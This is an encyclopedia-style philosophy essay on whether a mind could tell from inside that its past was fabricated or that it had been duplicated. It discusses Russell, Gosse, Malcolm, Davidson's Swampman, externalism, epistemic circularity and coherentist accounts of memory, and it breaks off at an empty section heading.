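# Could a mind tell from inside that it had been swapped or only just created?

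## The question and the basic argument

Scepticism about the past is a set of doubts about whether anyone can know, from what they have at present, that the past they seem to remember took place. In the best-known version, the whole world began a few minutes ago, memories included. In a related version about personal identity, the remembered past may be real but belong to someone else, because the mind that now remembers it is an exact duplicate that replaced the original. Hardly anyone has believed these things, but philosophers use them to work out what remembering consists of and how much knowledge requires.

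Suppose a woman wakes on Tuesday and remembers that on Monday she burnt a pan of rice and quarrelled with her brother on the phone. She half suspects that she dreamt the quarrel, so she checks her diary and finds both events recorded in her own handwriting. Most people would then be satisfied that the quarrel happened.

Suppose that during the night someone replaced both the woman and the diary with exact copies. The copy wakes, seems to remember the quarrel, opens the copied diary and finds the entry, so her check succeeds. It also succeeds if the woman, diary, pan and brother all came into being a minute ago, each in the state that such a Monday would have left it in. More evidence of the same sort does not help her. The pan was created already scorched, and if she rings her brother he will sulk, because he seems to remember a quarrel too. A diary is a good guard against a lapse of memory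 because a written entry and a memory normally go wrong separately. In these two cases a single cause produced both, so their agreement is no evidence about what happened on Monday.

Two terms keep the description neutral. An *apparent memory* is a present state that seems to be a memory, whether or not the remembered event happened. A *record* is any present thing that someone takes as a sign of a past event, such as a diary, a photograph, a fossil or a trace in the brain. With these the argument is short:

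1. Every check that a mind can make now uses present states: its apparent memories and its present experience of records.
2. The same present states could exist after a different past, or after no past at all.
3. So no check that a mind can make now excludes those other pasts.

The first premise covers more than diaries. Other people's testimony reaches the woman as words she hears now. The premise also covers the act of checking, since reading an entry takes several seconds, and by the last line she is relying on her memory of the first. Waiting for better evidence doesn't help, because she will have to remember what she was waiting for, and the new evidence will also be a present state when it arrives.

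In the second premise, "could" means only that the description contains no contradiction. The premise makes no claim about how often such things happen, or whether they ever do. A check "excludes" a past only if the check could not have come out the same way had that past been the real one. The conclusion concerns only what the mind can tell from inside. A neighbour who watched the swap may know what happened, and a careless copyist might leave a page out of the diary. The argument assumes that the copy has no such flaw and that nobody can tell the mind what happened.

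The conclusion that the woman does not know what she did on Monday requires a further premise, that a person knows something only if she can exclude every possibility in which it is false. This premise is demanding and needs its own defence. We would ordinarily say that a cook who reaches for the salt jar knows it holds salt, even though a glance at the jar cannot exclude the possibility that somebody filled it with a white powder that looks the same. If the premise is true, the cook does not know this any more than the woman knows what she did on Monday. Someone who rejects the premise can accept all three lines of the argument and still say that she knows about the quarrel.

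### Where the idea comes from

The argument began with geological records. Philip Henry Gosse, a naturalist, wrote *Omphalos* (1857) to reconcile the fossils with Genesis, and he reasoned from life cycles. A cow develops from an embryo, the embryo from an egg, and the egg from another cow. This cycle has no natural starting point, so a creator must start it partway through, and the new creature will carry marks of earlier stages that never happened. Adam, for example, would have had a navel (*omphalos* in Greek) although he never had a mother. Gosse called such unreal stages *prochronic* and real ones *diachronic*, and he held that the senses could not tell them apart.

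His best example is a tree-fern at the moment of its creation. A botanist who does not know the plant's origin counts about 150 old leaf scars on the stem, a dozen or so withering fronds and about a dozen fresh ones. He estimates that the fern grows six new fronds a year and concludes that it is at least thirty years old. He reasons well but is wrong, because the fern is "not five minutes old". In January 1858, a reviewer for The Spectator picked out the human version, in which a physiologist examines the newly made Adam and judges him to be between twenty-five and thirty.

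Near the end of the book, Gosse applied the idea to the whole world by supposing that God had created it in 1857. That world would have contained half-built houses, ruined castles, half-worn clothes and bird tracks in the mud from the first instant, because the world of 1857 contains such things. He thought geology would lose only its dates. He answered the charge that this made God a deceiver by saying that nobody puts rings in a tree to deceive. A full-grown tree of that kind has rings, and without them it would be something else. Whatever its merits as theology, the answer applies rather well to minds. A grown woman who woke with no apparent memories would not be much like a grown woman, so a creator who wanted one would have to supply the memories.

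Gosse did not take that step, and he exempted personal observation and historical testimony from the doubt. He told a story about two youths who watch a toy coach run round a table. They count twenty-two turns but cannot say when it started. A grocer's boy knows there have been twenty-six, because he saw the owner set it going. Gosse thought only the boy's evidence was worth anything. But the boy's only evidence is his apparent memory of the start, and a world created in 1857 with "cities filled with swarms of men" would include many boys with equally clear but false memories.

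In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell pointed out that everything that makes up a memory-belief happens at the time of remembering. The belief's existence does not logically require that the remembered event occurred, or that there was any past at all. In his example, the whole world might have begun five minutes ago, complete in every detail, with inhabitants who "remembered" a past that never existed. Russell argued that events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so nothing that happens now or later can disprove the hypothesis. This is the second premise of the argument above, applied to memories as well as fossils.

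People often quote the example without the qualification that follows it. According to a note by the Borges Center at the University of Pittsburgh, Russell added on the next page that he was not proposing it seriously. He called it "logically tenable but uninteresting", like every sceptical hypothesis, and said that he was using it to analyse what occurs when people remember. If a memory-belief could be just what it is without any past, then whatever leads a person to trust one recollection over another must be something present in the recollection, since nobody can compare it with the past event. Russell suggested that this was a feeling of familiarity, and that a separate feeling of pastness puts events in order.

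Two years later George Santayana (1923), in *Scepticism and Animal Faith*, also allowed that the world might have begun today, complete with "illusive memory". He went further than Russell by denying that feeling time pass gives us direct knowledge of an earlier moment. When we feel a change, the earlier and later phases are both before the mind together, with one marked as earlier. But an actual change requires that the first phase once existed alone, before the second. He compared this to the two parts of the Christian Bible. If the Old Testament really came first, there was a time when it existed by itself and nobody could call it old. Finding it bound with the New Testament, under that name, does not establish that there was such a time. Likewise, the sense of having just lived through something does not establish that one did, so the waking woman cannot be certain of even the last few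 seconds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Santayana* presents the book as an attack on the search for certain foundations. It follows the plan of Descartes's *Meditations* but reaches the opposite result, because a doubter who keeps going is left with a bare instant of awareness that supports no belief. Santayana did not recommend that anyone live this way. He thought philosophy has to begin in the middle of things, from what he called animal faith, the unreasoned trust in a world and a future that creatures need in order to act. He granted that such beliefs cannot be proved, so he disputed the argument's importance without trying to refute it, much as Russell had.

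### Four suppositions

Writers on this subject easily confuse several doubts. At least four need separating, because each, if correct, would make a different set of beliefs false.

*Solipsism* is the view that only one's own mind exists. If it is true, the woman is wrong about her brother, and wrong that the diary lies on the table when she is out of the room. She may still be right that she had a Monday, in the sense of a day's worth of experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* points out that the last survivor of a nuclear war could correctly believe that hers was the only mind without being a solipsist. The solipsist makes the stronger claim that "existence" can only ever mean her own existence and that of her mental states. Russell noted in 1948 that unless solipsism is true, it is not a single doctrine, because each reader who asserts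 it is saying that a different person exists alone.

*Solipsism of the present moment* is stricter. In its mild form, one can be certain only of one's experience at this instant, and in its strong form, nothing else exists. If the strong form is true, the woman is wrong about Monday and about the moment before she opened the diary. Russell and Santayana both thought that the ordinary solipsist is not justified in stopping short of this stricter view. Santayana imagined a solitary god who remembers his own past. The case is conceivable, but on reflection the god would have to admit that his past is a picture now before him, and that no new experience could confirm it. Russell's complaint was about consistency. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he argued that a solipsist who accepts events in his own future, or in a past he does not remember, is using principles of inference that would also support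 the beliefs he rejects. In *Non-Demonstrative Inference*, a chapter of his later book *My Philosophical Development*, he extended this argument to the solipsist's whole past and remarked that no solipsist had ever gone that far. Russell's complaint seems right, because if the woman cannot trust the diary on the grounds that it is only an experience, she can hardly trust an apparent memory, which is also only an experience.

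*Recent creation* is the supposition that a mind, or the whole world, began moments ago with apparent memories and records of a past that never happened. The brother still exists and the diary is still on the table, so the woman can go and look at both. But her beliefs about the past are false, because there was no quarrel and no rice. A creator is only one possible cause; physicists also discuss brains that form by chance. A simulation that someone started moments ago is recent creation too, with a programmer loading the apparent memories before running it. If he copied them from a living woman, the quarrel did happen, in that woman's life, and the case starts to resemble the next one.

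An *undetectable swap* is the replacement of a mind, or of whatever carries it, by an exact duplicate with the same apparent memories. In this case, the world has its full history. Someone did burn the rice and shout at the brother on Monday, as the diary records. The duplicate who reads the diary on Tuesday may be wrong only about who did these things.

The table shows what happens to four of the woman's beliefs. Here, solipsism of the present moment means the strong form, and recent creation means that the whole world was recently created.

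| Her belief on waking | Solipsism | Solipsism of the present moment | Recent creation | Undetectable swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My brother exists now | False | False | True | True |
| I had experiences yesterday | May be true | False | False | False, if a duplicate is a different person |
| A quarrel with my brother took place on Monday | False | False | False | True |
| I was the one who quarrelled with him | False | False | False | False, if a duplicate is a different person |

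The condition in the last column depends on an ambiguity in the word "same". Suppose that a man breaks his neighbour's mug while she is away, buys another of the same make, and puts it on her shelf. The two mugs are *qualitatively identical*, meaning that they are exactly alike in colour, weight, shape and anything else she might examine, but they are not *numerically identical*, because they are two mugs. She drinks from the new one for years and never notices. But her belief that her daughter gave her this mug is false, and she can't correct it by examining the mug. A thing can also stay numerically the same while its qualities change. If the man had only chipped the old mug, it would still have been the same mug, though no longer exactly as it was.

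A swapped mind is related to the original as the second mug is to the first, except that the duplicate has a belief about which one she is. She is a *subjective duplicate* of the woman who went to bed, which means that her present experience and apparent memories are exactly like those the original would have had on waking, including the conviction that she is that woman. She can learn what she is like by introspection, but not whether she is numerically the same as someone who existed on Monday. Santayana observed that identity needs two moments to hold between, and she can inspect only one. This difficulty would disappear if being the original consisted only in being exactly like her in every way a mind can notice.

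## Conceptual arguments: does a wholly false past make sense?

The basic argument depends on its second premise, that the same apparent memories and records could exist after a different past, or after no past at all. Russell thought this was obvious, but several later philosophers denied it. If they were right, the woman with the burnt rice has nothing to rule out, just as she needs no evidence that her brother isn't a married bachelor. The idea of a five-minute-old world whose people remember more than five minutes may be incoherent in the same way.

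### Could everybody misremember everything?

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm attacked Russell's supposition in lectures on memory reprinted in *Knowledge and Certainty* (1963). One of his points is that someone can misremember an event only if she remembers some of it correctly. Someone who remembers a dinner can be wrong about who came, but if there was no dinner, he held, she has no memory of it to be wrong about. He compared the two cases to a flawed diamond and a fake one (quoted in Schumacher, *Sobre la Facticidad de la Memoria*, 1997).

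This is a fair remark about the word "remember", which, like "know", applies only to what is true. Malcolm's own example was a man who learnt at school that Columbus discovered America in 1392. However well he has retained the lesson, we don't say he remembers that it happened in 1392. But the sceptic can agree that people in Russell's world only seem to remember last Monday, which is why Russell put the word in quotation marks. Schumacher reports that A. J. Ayer had already seen in 1956 that a person needs reason to think an event happened before she is entitled to say she remembers it, so calling it a memory cannot give her that reason.

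Malcolm's more ambitious argument concerns what it takes to talk about a past at all. Sydney Shoemaker, his colleague at Cornell, restated it in an encyclopedia article that Michael Tooley's *Epistemology Notes* quotes and criticises:

1. People have the past tense and the concept of remembering only if the sincere statements they make with them are mostly true.
2. If everyone's apparent memories were false, the statements they made from memory would be mostly false.
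3. So these people would not be making memory claims, and it is a contradiction to describe them as remembering a past that never happened.

The first premise draws on how we teach and translate. Parents would not think a child had learnt "blue" if he applied it to grass and trees, or "remember" if what he said he remembered usually turned out false. A translator who found that nearly all of a people's "memory claims" were false would decide she had mistranslated them.

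Tooley first gives the case for the ordinary view. Any one apparent memory could be false. If one is false, that does not guarantee that a second is true, and if two are false, that does not guarantee that a third is true. It is hard to see how many would have to be false before the next was guaranteed to be true. He also imagines a machine with a randomiser in its memory. When it sees a red object, it usually stores a "memory" of some other colour. If engineers could build it, the general accuracy of human memory is just a fact about how humans happen to work. Shoemaker would presumably say that the machine's states are not memories, so these considerations give neither side an advantage.

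Tooley's objections to the first premise are stronger. How much a translator should favour translations that make people's statements true depends on the subject. The preference should be strong for colour words, but a translator who meets people convinced that some local women have signed contracts with the devil can still translate their word for these women as "witch". Behaviour can also show what people believe when their statements are false. Suppose a man puts a red object under a cover on his right and a green one under a cover on his left. He then says something that seems to mean that he remembers putting the red one on the left, and when asked to fetch it, he lifts the left-hand cover. His action supports the translation and also shows that his memory is wrong. If he then says something that seems to mean "That's strange, I was sure it was here", that supports the translation further.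 Tooley admits that this last piece of evidence requires some working memory, because the man has to recall what he expected. It therefore supports the view that memory could be generally wrong, but not that it could always be wrong.

Russell's people would in any case soon meet Shoemaker's condition. Five minutes after the start, they would have five minutes of true memories. An outside translator who lived with them for a month would find that most of what they said about that month was true. She could translate their past tense on that basis and then discover that everything they said about the previous year was false. The argument applies even less to an undetectable swap, where most of what the duplicate says about Monday is true.

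James Cornman replied to Malcolm that Russell's supposition does express a logical possibility. In *On remembering an unreal past*, Naylor (1966) examined both positions and proposed a narrower incompatibility. Naylor held that there can be apparent memories or records of events that never happened, but that it is logically impossible for there to be both for the same events.

The proposal is attractive because it matches the way people check their memories, but whether it succeeds depends on what counts as a "record". If only something produced by a quarrel can be a record of it, then the record alone guarantees the quarrel and the apparent memory adds nothing. If forgeries count as records too, an apparent memory and a record can agree about an event that never happened. A boy's sister might forge a postcard from a holiday he never had, and talk about the holiday so often that he comes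 to "remember" it. Naylor's thesis is more plausible for the whole body of memories and records than for one postcard, but then it is close to Malcolm's claim with diaries added. Cornman replied within the year in a two-page note, *More on mistaken memory* (1966), maintaining that Naylor had not disposed of his objections to Malcolm.

### A supposition that nobody could test

Shoemaker asks how anyone could identify these people's utterances as memory claims, and concludes that they would not be memory claims. That step seems to assume *verificationism*, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. Malcolm had argued in this way about dreams. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, he saw no way to distinguish a man who misremembers his dream from a man who dreamt what he now reports, and concluded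 that the idea of misremembering a dream makes no sense. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied in 1965 that a claim can deserve acceptance without a direct check if it belongs to a simple, plausible system of explanation that predicts well.

A verificationist can also attack recent creation directly, using the sceptic's main point that nothing could disprove it. Russell had already granted this, and nothing could confirm the hypothesis either. If a hypothesis that no observation could test is meaningless, then so is this one.

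The verificationist argument applies equally to the ordinary view of the past. If "the world began five minutes ago" is meaningless, so is "the world did not begin five minutes ago", since no observation can decide between them. The woman wanted to keep the second statement. She might say that her belief about the rice is different because she can test it by looking at the pan, but a world created that morning would contain the same scorched pan. To count her look as a full test, the verificationist has to say that a statement about Monday is really a statement about the evidence for it that exists now.

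The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted that consequence. In a passage that Tooley quotes, he says that facts whose effects have completely disappeared pass into "the realm of possibility", so nobody can say that they took place, only that they were possible. He welcomed this because he thought everyone has moments of suffering or guilt that they would like to erase from existence as well as from memory.

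Suppose the woman hummed while the rice was cooking. Nobody heard her, she has forgotten it, and no trace remains in the kitchen or in her brain. On Łukasiewicz's view, it was true on Monday evening that she had hummed, but it is no longer true. Most people would say that she either hummed or did not, even if no evidence remains.

The verificationist could try to keep the statement about her humming meaningful by counting a statement as testable if someone in the right place could have tested it at the time. Anyone in the kitchen would have heard her. But Russell's supposition is then testable too, because anyone who was around six minutes ago would have refuted it by being there. To exclude it, the verificationist must require that people be able to test a statement now, which excludes the statement about the humming as well. Tooley thinks a theory of this kind is even less plausible than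 ordinary verificationism, and it is hard to see how any version could allow the statement about the humming while excluding Russell's supposition.

A milder complaint is that the supposition is useless. Isaac Asimov called the idea of a world created with apparent age irrelevant because nobody can prove or disprove it, and Robert Schadewald called it empty because it allows infinitely many rival creation dates. Reynolds (1994) reports both remarks in *Gosse and Omphalos*, a creationist's defence of Gosse, and concedes that Gosse's reasoning makes no date more probable than any other. But claims about the date can compete only if each is meaningful, so the complaint, if anything, supports the view that recent creation is a meaningful idea.

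Acock (1983), in *The Age of the Universe*, also relied mainly on competing suppositions. He constructed alternatives to Russell's hypothesis and used them to argue that each of the three most widely accepted answers to Russell fails. Philosophers use the same device on induction. Every observation that supports an ordinary prediction also fits countless strange ones, so a defence of induction fails if it supports all these predictions equally.

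Suppose someone says that "the world began five minutes ago" and "the world is billions of years old" describe the same thing, because they lead us to expect the same observations. By that standard, "the world began ten minutes ago" is a third description of it. But if the world is ten minutes old, somebody may have been in the kitchen seven minutes ago, and if it is five minutes old, nobody was, a difference that could matter in a murder trial. Fossils and diaries can't settle which description is right, because they fit all of these starting dates.

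Smith and Ward (1984), in *Are we Only Five Minutes Old?*, replied to Acock in the same journal, *Philosophy of Science*. They set out to show that Russell's hypothesis is defective as a cosmological explanation. This criticism presupposes that the hypothesis is meaningful, since a meaningless one couldn't explain anything, even badly. Later writers have mostly made the same assumption. Hinderliter (1990), in *More on Russell's Hypothesis*, used James Woodward's criteria for a scientific explanation to compare it with the "creation from nothing" that some physicists were proposing for the Big Bang. More recently, David Lu argued that if a universe can begin without a cause, ours probably began recently with the appearance of age. Linford, in *Universe Without a Cause*, rejects this reasoning, but both treat a recent beginning as something that could be true or false.

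### Thoughts without a history

The remaining argument starts from what makes an apparent memory a memory *of* anything. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera. According to *externalism* about mental content, thoughts are partly like this. What a thought is about depends on what caused it and on the thinker's surroundings, as well as on what is going on in the thinker's head.

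Donald Davidson gave the best-known illustration in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything wrong. Davidson thought it could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and could not mean what he meant by "house", because it had never learnt the word through contact with houses. He even doubted that it had any thoughts.

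If that is right, a mind that chance produced a minute ago does not have false beliefs about its past. It has no beliefs about a past. Baldwin (2001), in *Russell on Memory*, uses this idea against Russell and takes the theory of meaning from Russell's own book. *The Analysis of Mind* explains what a mental image means by its causes and effects. Baldwin's argument can be put in four steps:

1. What an apparent memory represents depends on its causal history.
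2. If there had been no past, apparent memories would have no such history and would represent nothing.
3. Our apparent memories do represent something.
4. So there was a past.

A defender of Russell might object to the first step, because Russell mentioned effects as well as causes, and a newly made mind's images have effects straight away. For example, the woman who "remembers" the quarrel picks up the phone to apologise. Many philosophers would also rather give up the theory behind Davidson's verdict than deny that Swampman thinks, because Swampman steps round puddles and answers questions exactly as Davidson would. Even if every step holds, the argument establishes only that there was some past. Baldwin allows that any particular memory may be false, so that past may not have included a quarrel on Monday.

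Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) contains a similar argument, whose limits are well known. Putnam imagined brains that have spent their whole existence in a vat, wired to a computer that supplies their experiences. Such a brain has had no contact with vats except by being in one, so its word "vat" refers at most to whatever in the computer regularly produces its experiences of vats. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore not about real vats, and it is false. The thought is also false when an ordinary person has it, so nobody can think it truly.

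This works only if the brains have always been in the vat. If surgeons removed a woman's brain last night after forty ordinary years, her words still mean what they meant yesterday, and her fear that she is a brain in a vat is correct. Duplicates present the same difficulty. A machine has to scan a woman before copying her, so a causal chain leads from the burnt rice through the original's brain to the duplicate's apparent memory. A photocopy of a photograph of one twin is still a picture of that twin. Likewise, the duplicate can think about Monday's rice and falsely believe that she burnt it. The argument from meaning therefore applies best to minds that arise by chance, like Swampman, and hardly at all to an undetectable swap. Gosse's creator is an intermediate case, since he might give meaning to memories he invented, as a novelist gives meaning to a letter that no real person sent.

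It is unclear whether a mind that arose by chance could use the argument. When the woman reflects that her memories mean something, whatever happens in her would also happen in a replica made by lightning. Baldwin replies that a sceptic who doubts whether we have meaningful thoughts cannot expect anyone to understand him. This is a good answer to an opponent in a debate, but it is less useful to the woman when she is alone. By herself, she seems able to conclude only that either there was a past or she is not now thinking about one. Michael McKinsey raised a related difficulty in 1991. If a person could know by reflection both what she is thinking and that such a thought requires certain surroundings, she could learn about her surroundings without looking. Similarly, the woman could prove that the world has a past without consulting any records. Philosophers disagree about which step to reject,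 but few are satisfied with such an easy proof.

Russell's 1912 view would have given her more. He thought that remembering puts a person in direct contact with the past, and that without this contact nobody could understand the word "past", any more than a man blind from birth could understand "light". Christoph Hoerl defends a related claim, that someone's grasp of what it is for things to happen at different times depends throughout life on having memories of particular events. Tooley would instead explain "earlier than" in terms of causation, which might allow a mind with no true memories to understand it. By 1913 Russell had limited the error-free kind of contact to roughly the last thirty seconds. Baldwin observes that this is enough to refute the hypothesis that the world began thirty seconds ago, but not the hypothesis that it began five minutes ago. Faria points out in *Memory as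 Acquaintance with the Past* that memory also fails Russell's requirement that acquaintance with a thing enable a person to tell it apart from other things. The woman may therefore be in contact with Monday without being able to tell this from a good imitation.

### Moving without noticing

The same weakness affects minds with ordinary histories. Paul Boghossian illustrated this in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) with a case based on Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet exactly like ours except that a different chemical fills the rivers and taps. The chemical looks and tastes like water, and the planet's inhabitants call it "water", but philosophers call it "twater".

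Suppose that someone moves a man to Twin Earth in his sleep. The next morning, his word "water" still means water. Most externalists think that after he has spent years drinking twater and talking about it with his neighbours, his new thoughts are about twater. He never feels a change. If someone then tells him that he was moved, but not when, he cannot say whether a thought he had some years ago was about water or twater. Boghossian reasons that the man has forgotten nothing, and that a person who once knew something and has forgotten nothing still knows it. Since the man does not know now what he was thinking, Boghossian concludes that he did not know at the time either. This conflicts with the ordinary assumption that people know what they are thinking while they think it.

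Peter Ludlow proposed to avoid it by accepting that the content of a person's memories changes as he moves between environments. The man has forgotten nothing, but his memory no longer contains what he once knew. A true memory can therefore become false without its owner doing anything. At twenty he remembered learning to swim in water, and he was right. At fifty, the same apparent memory is of learning to swim in twater, which he never did.

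Tyler Burge, who had introduced cases of slow, unnoticed switching, answered Boghossian in *Memory and Self-Knowledge* (1998) by denying that memories have to change in this way. He had argued earlier that some knowledge of one's own present thoughts is secure. When the man thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the larger thought contains the smaller one, so "water" means the same in both and he cannot be wrong about which liquid he has in mind. Burge held that memory can preserve content in a similar way, rather like a pronoun that refers to the person a speaker has just mentioned even if the speaker could not pick her out of a crowd. The move gives the man a new concept, but he can keep the old one, and when he recalls his childhood thought he thinks about water again. He fails the question "water or twater?" because answering it requires comparing two liquids, which he does not need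 to do to know what he is thinking.

The reply seems right about what it takes to know one's own thoughts, but Boghossian had already described a problem with it in *Externalism and Inference* (1992). In his example, Peter once saw the tenor Luciano Pavarotti floating on Lake Taupo. Years after unknowingly moving to Twin Earth, Peter hears the Pavarotti there sing and concludes that this singer once floated on Lake Taupo. If his memory has kept its old content, "Pavarotti" refers to two different men in his reasoning, so the inference is invalid, and he cannot discover this by thinking harder.

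The woman would be in Peter's position if someone had moved her years ago to a copy of her town that included a copy of her brother. Her oldest memories would be about one man and her recent ones about another, but she would think of both men as the one brother she has always quarrelled with. On Burge's account, her old memories are still about the first brother because a causal chain connects them to him. She cannot inspect that chain, and if lightning had created her during the night, she would not notice that there was none.

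## Theory of knowledge: can memory be trusted without an outside check?

If a wholly false past is possible, the woman with the burnt rice cannot rule it out. She might still have good reason to trust her memory, as the cook has good reason to trust the salt jar. But the cook can settle the matter by tasting the salt, while anything the woman might test her memory against involves remembering something else.

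### Using memory to test memory

Psychologists' tests of memory don't give her an outside check, because psychologists rely on memory to run them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* (2005), Thomas Senor imagines a psychologist, Sid, who reads pairs of words to volunteers. An hour later he gives them the first word of each pair and asks for the second. They do well, and Sid concludes that memory for such pairs is generally reliable. To reach that conclusion, he had to remember how to run an experiment, that these were the people who had heard the lists, and which person was which. Written notes help Sid only as much as the diary helps the woman, since he has to remember what they are notes of.

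Pure argument has the same difficulty, because anyone working through a proof longer than a line or two must remember the earlier steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* points out that even following a spoken sentence takes memory, just as reading the diary entry did. Memory is therefore a harder case than the senses, since a person can shut her eyes while she considers whether her sight is reliable, but she can't stop using her memory while she considers whether it is reliable.

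Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how much it harms an argument if a person can accept its premises only by relying on the source the argument defends. He distinguished this from logical circularity, where the conclusion is one of the premises and the argument is useless. He worked this out for sense perception and thought it plausible that memory is in the same position. An argument for trusting memory might be a long list of cases: on Tuesday I seemed to remember leaving my keys in my coat, and I had left them there; on Wednesday I seemed to remember paying the milkman, and I had paid him. If 97 per cent of the entries are successes, memory is reliable. The argument is not logically circular, because that conclusion appears nowhere in the list, but nobody could compile the list without trusting memory.

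Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing what she seems to remember as long as she has no reason to doubt it, even if she hasn't first established that memory is reliable. Her premises are then justified, and she can infer from them by ordinary induction that memory is reliable. This gives her a reason to trust memory that she lacked before. Alston admitted that the argument won't persuade anyone who really doubts memory, since that person rejects the premises. It may help someone who relies on memory in practice and wonders whether she has any grounds for doing so.

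A stricter rule would be that a source gives us knowledge only if we already know it is reliable. Under this rule nobody could begin, because checking a source means using either that source or another one that needs the same check. Alston's rule avoids this problem, but it seems to let in too much. A fortune-teller who checks her crystal ball by consulting it will find that it has an excellent record. Alston later raised this case himself. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, he said that if we ask whether a source is reliable, and learn only that if it is, its record will prove it, we have received "a stone instead of bread".

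Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne raises the same problem without any magic. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's petrol gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she believes on that basis that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After some weeks she concludes that the gauge is accurate. It is in fact accurate, but she has learnt nothing about its accuracy, because she would have noted that a broken gauge was right every time too. Richard Fumerton called using memory to justify memory "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

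Alston replies that the crystal ball is in fact unreliable, so the fortune-teller's premises are unjustified and her argument fails, however similar it looks. This is correct on his theory, but she cannot see the difference. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, quote Alston's 2006 concession that circular arguments will not separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. If the woman had come into being a minute ago, she could draw up the same list about her keys and the milkman, and every entry would be false.

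### What a newly made mind may believe

Since every proof of memory's reliability uses memory, many philosophers have instead asked what makes a belief based on memory justified. Four prominent answers differ on whether memory justifies the beliefs about the past held by a woman who came into being a minute ago, along with her diary and her scorched pan.

On the most generous view, an apparent memory justifies a belief unless there is some reason for doubt. John Pollock defended a view like this, and Matthew Frise describes several versions in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Epistemological Problems of Memory*. On this view, the newly made woman's false belief that she quarrelled with her brother is justified, because she has the same apparent memories as an ordinary woman and no reason to distrust them. If she learnt that half the women in her street had come into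 being that morning, she would have a reason for doubt and her belief would no longer be justified.

Critics object that the generous view makes beliefs too easy to justify. In an example of Senor's, a man comes to believe, for no reason, that President Kennedy loved green tea. The belief is unjustified when he forms it. But if by the next day he has forgotten how he came to believe it and simply seems to remember it, the belief is justified on the generous view. Some philosophers accept this result because, they argue, he has now lost his only reason to give up the belief.

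*Epistemic conservatism*, a close relative of the generous view, is the view that already believing something gives a person some reason to keep believing it. Frise objects with the case of Vic, whom a demon creates as an exact mental duplicate of a man called Ric. In his first instant Vic has no earlier beliefs to continue, so conservatism gives his memories no support. An instant later it supports them all, although nothing in his mind has changed.

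*Reliabilism* makes justification depend on how a belief came about. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows this. Memory mostly preserves beliefs formed earlier, so a remembered belief is normally justified only if it was justified when it entered memory. This handles the green tea case well. The result is harsh for the newly made woman. Her belief about a quarrel is unjustified because no justified belief about it ever entered her memory, yet an ordinary woman with exactly the same thoughts is justified.

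A duplicate of a living woman is a harder case. A reliabilist might count the copying machine as part of a reliable process, since most of the memories it passes on about the world and other people are true. But if the duplicate is a different person, every "I did this" memory it passes on is false. The duplicate could then be justified in believing that a quarrel she remembers took place, but not that she was in it.

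Reliabilism may well be right about what knowledge is, but the woman can't use it to tell whether her memories justify her beliefs, because she would first have to find out whether she is newly made.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a third answer in 1946, which is that memories support one another when they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* compares this to testimony in court, where several witnesses who tell the same story can secure a verdict that none could have secured alone. Lewis thought this works only if each memory has some credibility of its own and the memories are independent, so that one does not merely repeat another.

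### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose hail falls on one day in a hundred, and the woman wants to know whether it hailed last Monday. She asks ten neighbours who haven't discussed it with each other. If it hailed, each has a 60 per cent chance of remembering hail. If it didn't, each still has a 40 per cent chance of "remembering" it, perhaps by confusing Monday with another day. Each neighbour is therefore 1.5 times as likely to report hail if it hailed as if it didn't. All ten say they remember hail.

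The calculation is easiest with odds. A 1 per cent probability that it hailed means odds of 1 to 99. Each independent memory is weak evidence and multiplies those odds by only 1.5, but ten of them multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of ten, which is about 58. The new odds are 58 to 99, or a probability of about 37 per cent. Ten more neighbours with the same story would raise the probability to 97 per cent.

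The result changes a great deal if the memories fail either of Lewis's conditions:

| What the ten memories are like | They multiply the odds by | Probability that it hailed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and each 1.5 times likelier if it hailed | 58 | 37% |
| Independent, but each no better than chance | 1 | 1% |
| One neighbour's memory, which the other nine repeat | 1.5 | 1.5% |

In the middle row, each neighbour is as likely to remember hail if the day was dry as if it hailed. Each memory then multiplies the odds of hail by one, so the odds stay the same however many neighbours remember it. Olsson and Shogenji judge in *Can we trust our memories?* that Lewis was essentially right about this.

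They are less satisfied with his more hopeful claim, that agreement can make a conclusion probable enough to rely on. They find that a connection as strong as Lewis needs depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The hail example shows why the starting probability matters. If it had been one in a million, the same ten neighbours would have left the probability of hail below one in ten thousand. We could start with one in a hundred because somebody had kept count of hailstorms, but a person trying to justify memory from nothing has no such count. Olsson later wrote a book on the subject, *Against Coherence*. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that even a high degree of coherence cannot secure a high probability of truth.

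The more serious problem is independence. Suppose the world came into being this morning in exactly the state a real Monday would have left it in. The neighbours would say exactly what they would have said after a real Monday, including any disagreements. Their agreement therefore doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, however many neighbours the woman asks. Like the copied diary, their reports would not be independent, because a single act of creation would have made everything match.

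The newly made woman's memories fit together as well as anyone's, so Lewis's approach supports her false beliefs as strongly as an ordinary woman's true ones. A creator who made all the neighbours agree perfectly about a hailstorm might be easier to detect, because witnesses to a real one seldom agree that closely.

### A real past as the best explanation

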